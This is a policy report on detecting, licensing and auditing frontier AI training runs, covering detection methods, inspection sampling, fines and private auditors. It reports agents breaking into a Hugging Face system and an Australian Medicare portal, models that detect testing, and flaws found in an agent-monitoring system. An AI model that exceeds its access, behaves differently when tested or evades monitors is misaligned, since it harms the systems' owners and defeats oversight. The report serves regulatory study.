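Satellites can find large data centers by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 MW of heat, which usually means rows of cooling towers or large water chillers. The building may be only about 2,000 square meters, and according to Koopmanschap and Barten, only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling units look like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100s can fit in a 12-meter shipping container.

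The evidence for a detection cut-off at about 10 MW is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a single analysis by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose automatic classifier for satellite images found every data center above 10 MW in his sample and missed four smaller ones. A government with better images and other intelligence could probably do better. If the cut-off is right, a 10^26 run at 51 MW would usually be visible, but a 10^25 run at 5 MW might not be.

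These estimates apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. A 10^26 run, at 37,000 chips, falls within that range.

Private groups already track large AI data centers using public sources. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that the group's public database covered 13 American sites at launch, holding about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or 15 percent of the world total. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that analysts find sites through news reports and satellite images, then estimate their capacity from building permits and company disclosures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions a similar model that the research firm SemiAnalysis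 sells to companies. An agency could buy or copy much of this work in its first year. But the data centers that make the news mostly belong to companies the agency would already know about.

Electricity records could also help an agency find unreported runs, because AI data centers draw a large, steady load day and night. But so do other businesses, including the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the U.S. Energy Information Administration has identified. A training run of 10^24 operations would draw half a megawatt, which would be hard to distinguish from the loads of many medium-sized commercial customers.

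At a known site, a faster meter could show whether training is under way. During training, all the chips compute together at high power and then exchange results at lower power, about once a second, so the whole building's power draw rises and falls in a regular cycle. Answering users' questions doesn't produce this cycle, because requests arrive irregularly and the mix of work changes from step to step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that tracks the cycle as it speeds up and slows down. Using five-minute recordings from a meter that took at least two readings per second, it detected at least 96 percent of training runs whose operators made no attempt to hide them.

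The false-alarm rate was 1 percent. At one recording every five minutes, that would mean about three false alarms a day at a site that was not training a large model, so an agency would have to look for a pattern over hours before acting. The recordings were all simulated because Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real site. Other machines with a similar cycle can also set off the detector. Someone would have to install the meter, so it can't help with a data center that the agency has not found.

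### Staff who report their employers

A large training run involves many people, any of whom could report it. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors listed in the papers on three models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4 (excluding staff from its partner Microsoft), 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centers.

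Baker and colleagues suggest anonymous reporting, financial rewards and regular meetings between inspectors and employees. These measures need no new technology and would work at any compute threshold. Employees might also reveal an undeclared run unintentionally, if their accounts in interviews did not match. But nobody knows how reliable these methods would be, because that depends on how many people know about the run and how loyal they are. A developer that kept the work to a small, trusted group would be harder to catch, and AI systems that do more of the engineering could make such groups smaller.

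A whistleblower also has to know that the run was supposed to be reported. An engineer can see that a model is training, but might reasonably assume that the company's lawyers have filed the form. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has told the government. This would especially help an agency that relied on registration, because employees could check the declared compute against what they had seen.

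### Logs on the chips

Under Shavit's 2023 proposal, software built into the chips would, at random moments, store a short digital fingerprint of the piece of the model's weights that a chip was holding. The developer would keep a full record of the run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. An inspector would pick a chip and ask for the training record matching its fingerprints. Both sides would then check that the record was genuine by rerunning short stretches of the training on computers they both trusted.

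The inspector can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a run uses n of the world's N chips, a chip picked at random has a chance n/N of having taken part, and the chance that s random picks all miss the run is (1 − n/N)^s. The agency chooses s large enough to make that chance small. Shavit aimed for a 90 percent chance of catching a run within 30 days, and he allowed for chips that had not yet saved any weights.

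With 10 million H100s in the world, catching a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 6,000 chip inspections a year, and catching one the size of Google's older model PaLM (2.56 × 10^24 FLOP) would take about 299,000. For a run of about 10^25 FLOP on faster chips, Shavit estimated 232,000 inspections a year. That would occupy about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, had in 2021.

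This calculation depends on a complete list of chips, because inspectors cannot sample chips they don't know about. It also needs logging software on each chip, which many chips already sold could not run securely. The check on the developer's records is the least certain part. When Shavit wrote, researchers had already shown ways to fool existing methods for proving how a model was trained, and he left finding a secure one as an open problem.

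Later researchers have looked at equipment outside the chip, which the agency could add to existing data centers. Devices on the network cables could record the traffic between chips, and power sensors could show whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity used. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe an accounting method in which the operator shows that it used so many of its chip-hours for other work that too few remained for a large training run. Baker and colleagues judged that developers could probably get around both the on-chip and the external methods until much more research had been done. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that inspectors fingerprint all traffic in and out of a data center, but leaves the problem of undeclared chips "fully outside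 of the scope".

Most of this research assumes that a foreign government is hiding the training run with help from its chipmakers and cloud companies. An American agency watching American companies would have an easier job. It could usually trust suppliers' sales and billing records, so a developer that hid a run would need its suppliers to lie as well. That makes secure chips much less urgent for a domestic license than for a treaty.

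### What existing law allows

An agency could use satellite images without a new law, since anyone can buy them. Some legal powers to collect the rest of the information already exist, but they have gaps. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from the Institute for Law & AI from around 2024, covers eleven groups of powers, none of which would support a full licensing system.

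The most useful legal power for finding runs is section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, which lets the President obtain information from industry "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". In early 2024, the Commerce Department used the Act to make developers report on their most powerful models. Past surveys under section 705 had mostly been one-off studies of an industry, so a permanent reporting duty was unusual. Some Republican officials and industry groups questioned whether it was legal. The Act was due to expire in September 2025, so an agency can rely on it only if Congress has extended it.

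Export controls give the government some information about chips going abroad. When the Institute for Law & AI wrote its memo, exporters needed a license to send advanced chips to China. These rules cover sales to foreigners, so the government learns little from them about who holds chips at home. The Center for AI Policy's hardware permit would have provided that information for large collections of chips.

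### Do falling costs put enforcement out of reach?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, made the best-known case that a license can't be enforced. They argued that developers who mean harm would ignore it, and the government would have to watch data centers to catch them. As training gets cheaper, there would be more data centers to watch, and the surveillance would become "increasingly draconian". They cited a 44-fold fall in the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. They also cited Falcon, then one of the best open language models, which took 384 chips and 60 days to train, at a cost they put below $1 million.

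Falcon's training run would have been too small for any of the American thresholds. Its developers used an older and slower chip than the H100, and even 384 H100s would have performed only about 7 × 10^23 operations in that time, below the 10^24 threshold in the Center's draft. The example is therefore weak evidence of how hard it would be to police a 10^26 threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that licensing only the largest runs was "perhaps" more feasible, but thought it would still need extraordinary government powers unless every capable developer complied, and would gain "a few years" at most.

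The usual reply is that the agency only needs to watch the frontier. Shavit had already argued that the largest runs may be the most concerning, because they produce new abilities that society has had no time to prepare for. The agency would not watch small runs that repeat what frontier models could do two years earlier, but it would at least have seen the original models, and the government would know what they could do.

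How long satellite detection stays useful depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. Detection becomes unreliable at about 10 MW, which is enough to run 7,100 H100s, or roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. To stay below that level, developers would have to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using about a fifth of the compute. This would take about one year at the fastest yearly improvement factor Epoch AI cites (5.3) and nearly three years at the slowest (1.8). More efficient chips would shorten both times because they do more computation per megawatt.

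Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of a "few years" therefore looks about right, or slightly generous. The two sides disagree about how much those years would help. If a model becomes dangerous once it can help someone make a biological weapon, a delay of one to three years helps only if defenders use the time. Monitoring frontier training runs catches most of the danger if it comes mainly from new abilities, because each new ability appears first in a run that is hard to hide.

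Their claim that the agency would need extraordinary powers is also weaker when the licensing threshold is high. At 10^26 FLOP, the agency would need the power to obtain chipmakers' invoices and cloud bills and to question a few dozen companies, and many regulators have similar powers. At 10^24, it would have to account for a few hundred chips anywhere in the country, which comes much closer to the surveillance they describe.

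Their second objection was that licensing would concentrate the industry in a few companies, so a flaw in one widely used model would affect thousands of products. This is in tension with the first objection, because licensing can only concentrate the industry if it stops people from training models. Both can be right if licensing stops newcomers who obey the law but misses those who don't, which would be the worst outcome for an agency.

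### Training spread over several sites

Much of the physical evidence of a large training run depends on the run taking place at one large site. Developers have traditionally put a run's chips close together because the chips constantly exchange results, and slower connections leave them idle. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that training across many smaller clusters was increasingly successful. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this trend, along with better hardware, to make any fixed compute threshold harder to enforce.

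Splitting a training run across several sites would make satellite images much less useful, because each site could look ordinary. A register like the one in S.5616 would also miss some runs, because it adds up only the machines at one location. Adding up all the machines one owner controls would work better. Sales records would be affected much less, since the developer still has to get the chips from somewhere and may need more of them because of slow connections between sites. Baker and colleagues also expect whistleblower programs to keep working.

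Training on very large numbers of ordinary consumer graphics cards would be harder to detect, because none of the chip registers would cover them. Baker and colleagues think this would defeat the technical methods, although with so many participants, more people could report it. A developer would presumably choose this route only if it could not get specialised chips.

### Training in other countries

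A U.S. license requirement would not bind a foreign company training abroad. S.5616 would have covered a foreign model only if people in the United States could use it. That would have given the government some control over products sold to Americans, but none over a model that a foreign developer kept for itself.

The government could still learn about many of these runs. It could photograph a foreign data center by satellite without that country's permission, whereas it would need access to the country's airspace to use aircraft and help from its utilities to get power records. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, updated on November 23, 2026, lists a report from earlier that month on a Huawei data center in China, so independent analysts are studying sites there too. Images of a foreign data center would show its size but rarely which company was training what.

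An American developer might also move its training abroad to avoid the license. If the rule covered the company's training anywhere in the world, as some taxes cover worldwide income, the developer would still have to file. To detect an unreported run, the agency would then depend on the company's accounts and staff, and on foreign cloud providers that would not have to answer its questions. Chip sellers' export records would show large shipments to the new site if the chips left from the United States or the sellers had to report foreign deliveries.

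## How would an agency check the developers it has licensed?

Inspecting a training run that a developer has declared is much easier than finding a hidden one. The agency would know where the run is and whom to ask, and the developer keeps records of nearly everything an inspector might want to see. But because the developer wrote those records, the agency would need evidence from someone else, such as a cloud provider's bills, or evidence it can produce itself, such as its own tests of the model. Most current proposals would leave much of this work to private auditors paid by the developers.

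### What an inspector could verify

| What the license covers | Evidence an inspector could use | What could stay in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used | Chip invoices, cloud bills, power readings, training logs | The exact total, if it is close to a threshold |
| Data and purpose | Samples of the data, the scoring rules for reinforcement learning, interviews with staff | Whether the inspector saw all the data |
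| Dangerous capabilities | The agency's own tests on saved copies of the model | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out |
| Security of the weights | Access records, staged attempts to steal the weights | Weaknesses that nobody tried to exploit |
| Conditions of the license | Release dates, lists of users, incident reports | How the company uses the model internally |

Compute is the easiest item to check from outside. Suppose a developer that trains on H100s declares 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under a threshold of 10^26, and its cloud provider billed it for 95 million chip-hours. If the chips averaged 35 percent of their top speed, those hours would produce about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the developer should have applied for a license. But the average could be anywhere from 25 to 50 percent, which puts the total between 8.6 × 10^25 and 1.7 × 10^26. The bill would justify asking for the training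 logs, which an inspector could then test by rerunning short stretches of the training, as Shavit proposed.

Data and purpose are harder to check. An inspector can read samples of the training data and look at the scoring rules, which show what behaviour the developer rewarded. But nobody can read the whole dataset behind a frontier model, and a developer that wanted to hide a collection of virology papers would leave it out of what it handed over. Interviews help here, as whistleblowers do with undeclared runs, because many employees know what went into the model.

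To test a model's capabilities, the agency needs the right version of the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), a post by a company that tests models for deception, argues that testing only the finished model would have missed the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. How well the developer monitors the model also matters. Some models can tell when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is less reassuring.

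Developers have already shown outsiders some of this evidence voluntarily. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four developers gave METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. Each developer decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. An agency could make the same access a condition of the license, without giving the developer a say over what officials learn.

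Even with full access, an agency would have to interpret test results. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend are still very hard to build. If attackers stole the weights in a staged attack, that would prove security was inadequate, but a failed attempt would show only that those particular attackers failed. Bad results are therefore more informative than good ones, and recording a developer as "passed" would overstate what the agency knew.

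All these checks depend on records made at the time. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without them. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers keep audit reports and the supporting materials for at least five years, but that would not cover a training log that no auditor asked for. A license to train could require the developer to keep logs from the first day of the run.

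### How many records to inspect

An agency could not check every record this closely, so it would inspect a sample. Suppose 12 developers, the number Epoch AI found above 10^25 FLOP, each file a quarterly compute report, and three of the year's 48 reports are false. If an inspector picks 10 reports at random, the chance that all three false ones are among the 38 left over is (38 × 37 × 36) / (48 × 47 × 46), or about 49 percent. The agency therefore has about a 51 percent chance of catching at least one false report. That chance rises to about 81 percent with 20 inspections and about 95 percent with 30.

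These figures assume that inspectors recognise every false report they open. If they recognise only half, the chance of catching at least one is 28 percent with 10 inspections and 51 percent with 20, so 20 hurried inspections would be about as effective as 10 thorough ones.

The 51 percent is the agency's chance of finding at least one false report. It applies to a single developer only if that developer filed all three. If three developers filed one each, each would have a 10 in 48, or 21 percent, chance of being caught.

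### When cheating would pay

A developer that cared only about money would file a false report if the gain were larger than the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose a false report lets a developer avoid a delay and earn an extra $40 million. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act sets its main penalties at up to $1 million per violation and counts every day as a new violation, so a false report that stood for 90 days could cost the developer up to $90 million.

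A developer that filed one false report would face an expected fine of about $19 million if the agency inspected 10 reports, and $37.5 million if it inspected 20. Cheating would be profitable in both cases, though only slightly in the second. The agency would have to inspect 22 of the 48 reports to make cheating unprofitable, and more if inspectors sometimes missed a false report or courts imposed less than the maximum fine.

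The bill's penalty for false information in the yearly registration statement is much smaller, at $10,000 a day, or $900,000 over 90 days. That would not deter a developer with $40 million to gain, even if the agency inspected every statement.

Fixed fines also matter less to larger companies. The bill's revenue test for a "very large" developer is $5 billion over 36 months, or about $4.6 million a day. A fine of $1 million a day would be about 22% of revenue for a developer that just meets the test, but about 2% for one with ten times the revenue.

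A licensing agency would have a stronger threat, because it could suspend a developer's license. A suspension would cost a larger developer more in lost sales. But the threat works only if the developer believes officials would carry it out, and they might hesitate if many businesses and government offices relied on the company's models.

Personal penalties are another option. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework that would require executives to sign safety and compliance certifications every quarter, under penalty of perjury. An executive who risks prison for signing a false certification has a reason to refuse, even when the company would gain from cheating.

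### Choosing records by risk

An agency could improve its odds of catching a false report by inspecting suspicious ones first. It might flag reports that don't match the power readings, or that come from a developer whose safety staff have just resigned. AI might help decide what to flag. If the agency flagged 12 of the 48 reports as high-risk and had time for 10 inspections, it could inspect all but two of the flagged reports.

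| How the agency spends 10 inspections | Two of the three false reports are flagged | None of the false reports is flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 at random from the 48 | 51% | 51% |
| 5 flagged, 5 others | 73% | 37% |
| 8 flagged, 2 others | 91% | 16% |

The percentages are the chances of catching at least one false report. Good flags raise the chance from 51 to 91 percent, but bad ones can be worse than picking at random. Developers would also learn what attracts an inspection. If late filing did, for example, a cheater would file on time. An agency should therefore keep some inspections random, so that no developer can be sure of avoiding one. An even split between flagged and random inspections gives up some of the benefit of good flags to limit the damage from bad ones.

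### Private auditors in current law and proposals

The main American schemes would all rely on private auditors, rather than government inspectors, to do most of the checking. They differ in who vets the auditors and what the auditors check.

| Scheme | Who vets the auditor | What the auditor checks | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Nobody in advance | Whether the developer follows its own safety framework | Every year |
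| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Commerce Department, by license | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | At least every six months |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody in advance | Whether the developer keeps its safety commitments | Every year |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Commerce Department, by registration | The developer and its frontier models | Periodically |
| White House accord | The company that hires it | Model safety | Continuing |

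The yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act would check whether a developer followed its own framework, so a developer that promised little could pass easily. Bullock (2026) notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that xAI satisfies California's transparency law with a framework that describes its safety practices only in cursory, general terms. An auditor could truthfully report that a company had followed such a document. The bill would let the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks, and the value of the audits would depend heavily on those requirements.

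The independent verification organizations (IVOs) would have the broader job of judging whether the very large developers' safeguards are good enough, including for models used only inside the company. The bill gives them a right of access to unredacted records, staff and systems. An IVO would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials saw it. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its planned fixes, and the IVO would have seven days to say whether they were adequate. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The department could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident or to check an earlier IVO's findings.

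Developers might still ignore the advice. Bullock found it unclear what would happen to a developer that hired an auditor, opened its records and then did nothing under the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that led to the FRONTIER Act. The July bill adds penalties for missing or misleading replies to an IVO, but it does not plainly make the recommended fixes mandatory. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour unless someone else has the power to act on their findings. A licensing agency would have that power, since it could refuse the next permit until the developer had made the fixes.

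Illinois has already passed its audit law. Bullock thinks its audit rules are well designed but too vague to work alone, because they require auditors to have "demonstrated competence" without giving any state agency explicit power to define that term. California's auditor registry would give officials a list of auditors, but being listed is a weaker credential than a license that an agency can refuse or revoke.

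Anthropic has drafted its own bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the framework behind it would cover only developers of very large models, and only those with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or yearly AI research spending above $1 billion. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays an October 2026 account by Politico, developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. If that wording is exact, an evaluator who found a serious problem halfway through a long assessment would not yet have to tell anyone in government.

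The government's powers would also be narrower than under the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary order a halt to a model. The Commerce Department would instead have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the order. Bullock wrote on X that the proposal was "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reported.

Six technology companies signed the White House accord in September 2026. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they later agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by January 31, 2027. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that missed these dates would risk embarrassment but no fine.

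### Why governments hand audits to private firms

Auditors can pay more than the civil service and can specialise. Testing whether a model can help build a weapon takes very different skills from testing whether thieves can steal its weights. An IVO could subcontract parts of an assessment while remaining responsible for the whole. An agency with a small staff could then concentrate on checking the auditors.

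Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a single central regulator would adapt too slowly, because developers now change their models almost weekly. He proposes several private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, which would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Developers that chose to join would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The scheme would let regulators compare methods while nobody knows which is best. But it would cover only the developers that volunteered, so it could not replace a mandatory license.

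Private auditors might also restrain the government. The Cato Institute thinks they could guard against officials who use unfounded safety claims to block models from companies they dislike. This partly answers the objection that licensing would let the agency favor some companies over others, since officials would have to explain why they disagreed with an outside report. But it works only if the auditors are independent of both the government and the industry, and the FRONTIER Act would require them to have a government license.

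Private auditing would not necessarily start sooner. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the rules and would then have to license an IVO. Developers would have up to a year after the first IVO was licensed to hire one, so their deadline could easily be more than 18 months after the bill became law.

### The problem of who pays

The main objection is that auditors have a reason to please the companies that hire them. Bullock expects a race to the bottom under the Illinois law, in which auditors compete to cause their customers the least trouble. The market for IVOs would make this worse, because only a handful of developers would meet the spending and revenue tests. If an IVO with three clients lost one for being too strict, it would lose a third of its business.

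The rule that payment must not depend on the result stops a developer from paying a bonus for a clean report, but the developer could still hire a different auditor next year. The FRONTIER Act also bars financial ties between a large developer and its yearly auditor, and it would require conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs. Those rules could limit the most obvious conflicts, but an auditor that hopes for repeat business still has a conflict of interest even if it owns no shares in the developer.

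American aviation shows the risk of a regulator leaving checks to the company it oversees. For years, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had allowed Boeing employees to review and approve parts of Boeing's aircraft designs on the agency's behalf. These employees knew the aircraft better than FAA staff did, and the arrangement let the agency certify complex designs without hiring thousands of engineers. Boeing then developed the 737 MAX with a flight-control system called MCAS, which could automatically push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. The system contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

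The approval process failed partly because of pressure on the people doing the checks. In a 2016 Boeing survey, cited in a 2020 report by the majority staff of the House Transportation Committee, 39 percent of the company's authorised representatives who responded perceived potential undue pressure. The FAA also lacked information. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know about the change. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The agency therefore approved manuals and training that did not mention MCAS.

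IVOs would have one advantage over Boeing's representatives, because they would not be the developer's employees. But they would depend on the developer for information, as the FAA did, and employees could hide a change from them too. An independent auditor would have found the MCAS problem only by looking at the later version of the system and asking what had changed. AI developers change their models much more often than Boeing changes its aircraft, so an auditor's report could be out of date within weeks. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by requiring an IVO to file a supplemental report within seven days of determining that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds.

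### Ways to keep auditors honest

The agency could choose the auditor and collect the fee itself. The auditor's future work would then depend on the agency, and a developer could not dismiss an auditor for being strict. The FRONTIER Act already has the Commerce Department collect fees from large developers to pay for registration, so a larger fee could also pay for audits. Developers would keep the right to object to an auditor that also worked for a rival. None of the schemes described here takes this approach.

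The agency could also repeat a sample of the audits. If it redid two of every ten, an auditor that approved everything would run a real risk of losing its license. A cheating developer faces the same calculation, but an IVO earns much less than a frontier developer, so losing its license would be a stronger threat. The FRONTIER Act's power to order an extra assessment would allow these repeat audits, though another private IVO would usually do the work. To judge the results itself, the agency would need enough technical staff.

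After the crashes, Congress in 2020 required the FAA to approve each Boeing employee who acts on the agency's behalf and set penalties for companies that interfere with those employees. An AI agency could likewise approve lead auditors by name and protect them from retaliation. Cooling-off periods address another conflict of interest by stopping auditors from taking a job at a company they have just audited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes such periods among the protocols for its outside assessors.

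The FRONTIER Act relies heavily on the threat of an auditor, or IVO, losing its license. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an auditor's license if the models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the auditor had warned about the flaw and the developer had failed to act. This gives auditors a strong reason to write down their doubts. They might list every minor doubt to protect themselves, which would make it harder for officials to spot the serious ones.

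In return, the bill would protect licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This immunity would make it easier to recruit auditors, since few firms could afford insurance against a catastrophe. But Bullock thinks only the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit would discourage developers in Illinois from hiring rubber-stamp auditors. The FRONTIER Act would largely remove that prospect for auditors. If the department were reluctant to revoke licenses, little else would stop an IVO from approving everything. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, report each year on whether IVOs remained independent of the industry.

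### What the 2026 incidents show about self-reporting

Any system of checks still needs developers to report incidents between audits. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the government learned on September 10, 84 days after the entry. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face break-in.

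The delay had two parts that call for different remedies. For at least six weeks, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, and a reporting rule cannot make a company disclose something it has not noticed. OpenAI then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out.

The FRONTIER Act would shorten only the second part. It would require developers to report a critical safety incident, including loss of control of a model, within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. Under that rule, officials would have heard about the Medicare case in August or the first days of September, still at least six weeks after the event. The report would also have gone to the U.S. Commerce Department, and someone would have had to pass it on to Australia.

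A strict reporting deadline can even discourage a company from looking for incidents. If the deadline runs from when a developer learns of an incident, a company that searches its logs thoroughly will have more to report and explain than one that does not. An agency could counter this by requiring developers to search their agents' logs at fixed intervals and by fining them for incidents that a reasonable search would have found. Inspectors could then check the logs of a random sample of agents, using the same arithmetic as for compute reports.

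There may have been many more incidents than are publicly known. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. No court has yet tested these claims. If the number is roughly right, an agency that relied on what developers chose to publish would have seen only a small fraction of the incidents. Lau and colleagues note that Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

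### Evaluators who work inside the company

Several developers have responded to the 2026 incidents by inviting outside researchers into their offices. These embedded evaluators see internal models, logs and documents over weeks or months, so they can notice problems that the company has missed or not reported. They have better access than an auditor who arrives once a year and reads what the developer has prepared.

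An early trial at OpenAI showed that this can work. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to the company from July 21 to August 11. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

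Two people found these flaws in three weeks, which suggests that the company's own checks had left a lot undone. The review covered the monitoring system through July 21, a period that includes the Medicare intrusion. But testing how an agent could evade a monitor is different from searching old logs for incidents the monitor missed, and an agency would want both.

Anthropic went further in October 2026 by giving six METR researchers company laptops, office space and the same kind of internal tools that its own risk teams use, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories that it defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The researchers do not see customer data, attorney-client privileged material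 or details of model architecture.

Excluding architecture would matter for a license based on compute, because an evaluator who couldn't see the model's size would have to rely more on the developer's logs to check the FLOP total. METR may not need this information to assess risk, but an agency's inspector would need it to check compute.

OpenAI's programme, which it announced on November 16, is more limited. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack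 messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The terms also limit what the assessors can publish. The blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying it cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly meets OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord but falls short of Altman's pledge. He still welcomes it because OpenAI adopted it voluntarily and he considers the four assessors credible.

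Staffing is another limit. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six researchers cannot audit a frontier developer, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He is right that such a team can't vouch for the parts of the company it had no time to examine, though he may be too pessimistic about what it can find, given the results of the OpenAI trial. Few organisations have the necessary skills, and one of them, METR, already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

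Anthropic compared its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep resident examiners inside the largest banks. Bank examiners work for the regulator and have access by law, whereas METR has access because Anthropic invited it. Neither company's published terms require the evaluators to report to the government. A licensing agency could make access for evaluators a condition of the license. The evaluators would then report serious findings to the agency without asking the company first, and a developer that removed them would lose its permission to train.

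## How many staff and how much money would the agency need?

If 15 developers filed a total of 240 applications a year and each application took 400 hours to review, the agency would need about 60 reviewers, at a cost of roughly $30 million a year. Ten times as many applications would require 600 reviewers and about $300 million. Both estimates depend on the 400-hour figure, which looks high compared with the review time for an export license and much too low compared with that for a new drug. Developers could cover the cost with fees that would be tiny compared with what they spend on AI. Hiring people who understand frontier models would be harder, because the companies under review pay them far more.

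### The offices that test frontier models now

| Body | Money a year | Staff | What it tests | What it can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (United States) | Up to $10 million | Small teams | Hacking, help with weapons, resistance to attacks | Nothing |
| AI Security Institute (United Kingdom) | About $80 million | More than 100 technical staff | Hacking, chemical and biological risks, autonomy, safeguards | Nothing |
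| AI Office (European Union) | Part of the European Commission's budget | More than 125, across all its work | Systemic risks of the largest models, partly through contractors | Sale of a model in the EU |

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) puts at about $80 million. The administration has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

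CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models for dangerous abilities such as offensive hacking and help with developing weapons, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. NIST says CAISI also tests whether an attacker can hijack a model with hidden instructions or talk it out of its safeguards, and works on detecting backdoors planted in models.

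Leading companies submit their models to CAISI voluntarily. CAISI has also published assessments of freely downloadable Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, but NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that it has revealed little about its methods. A licensing agency would have to reveal more, because a company denied a license would want to know how the agency had reached its decision.

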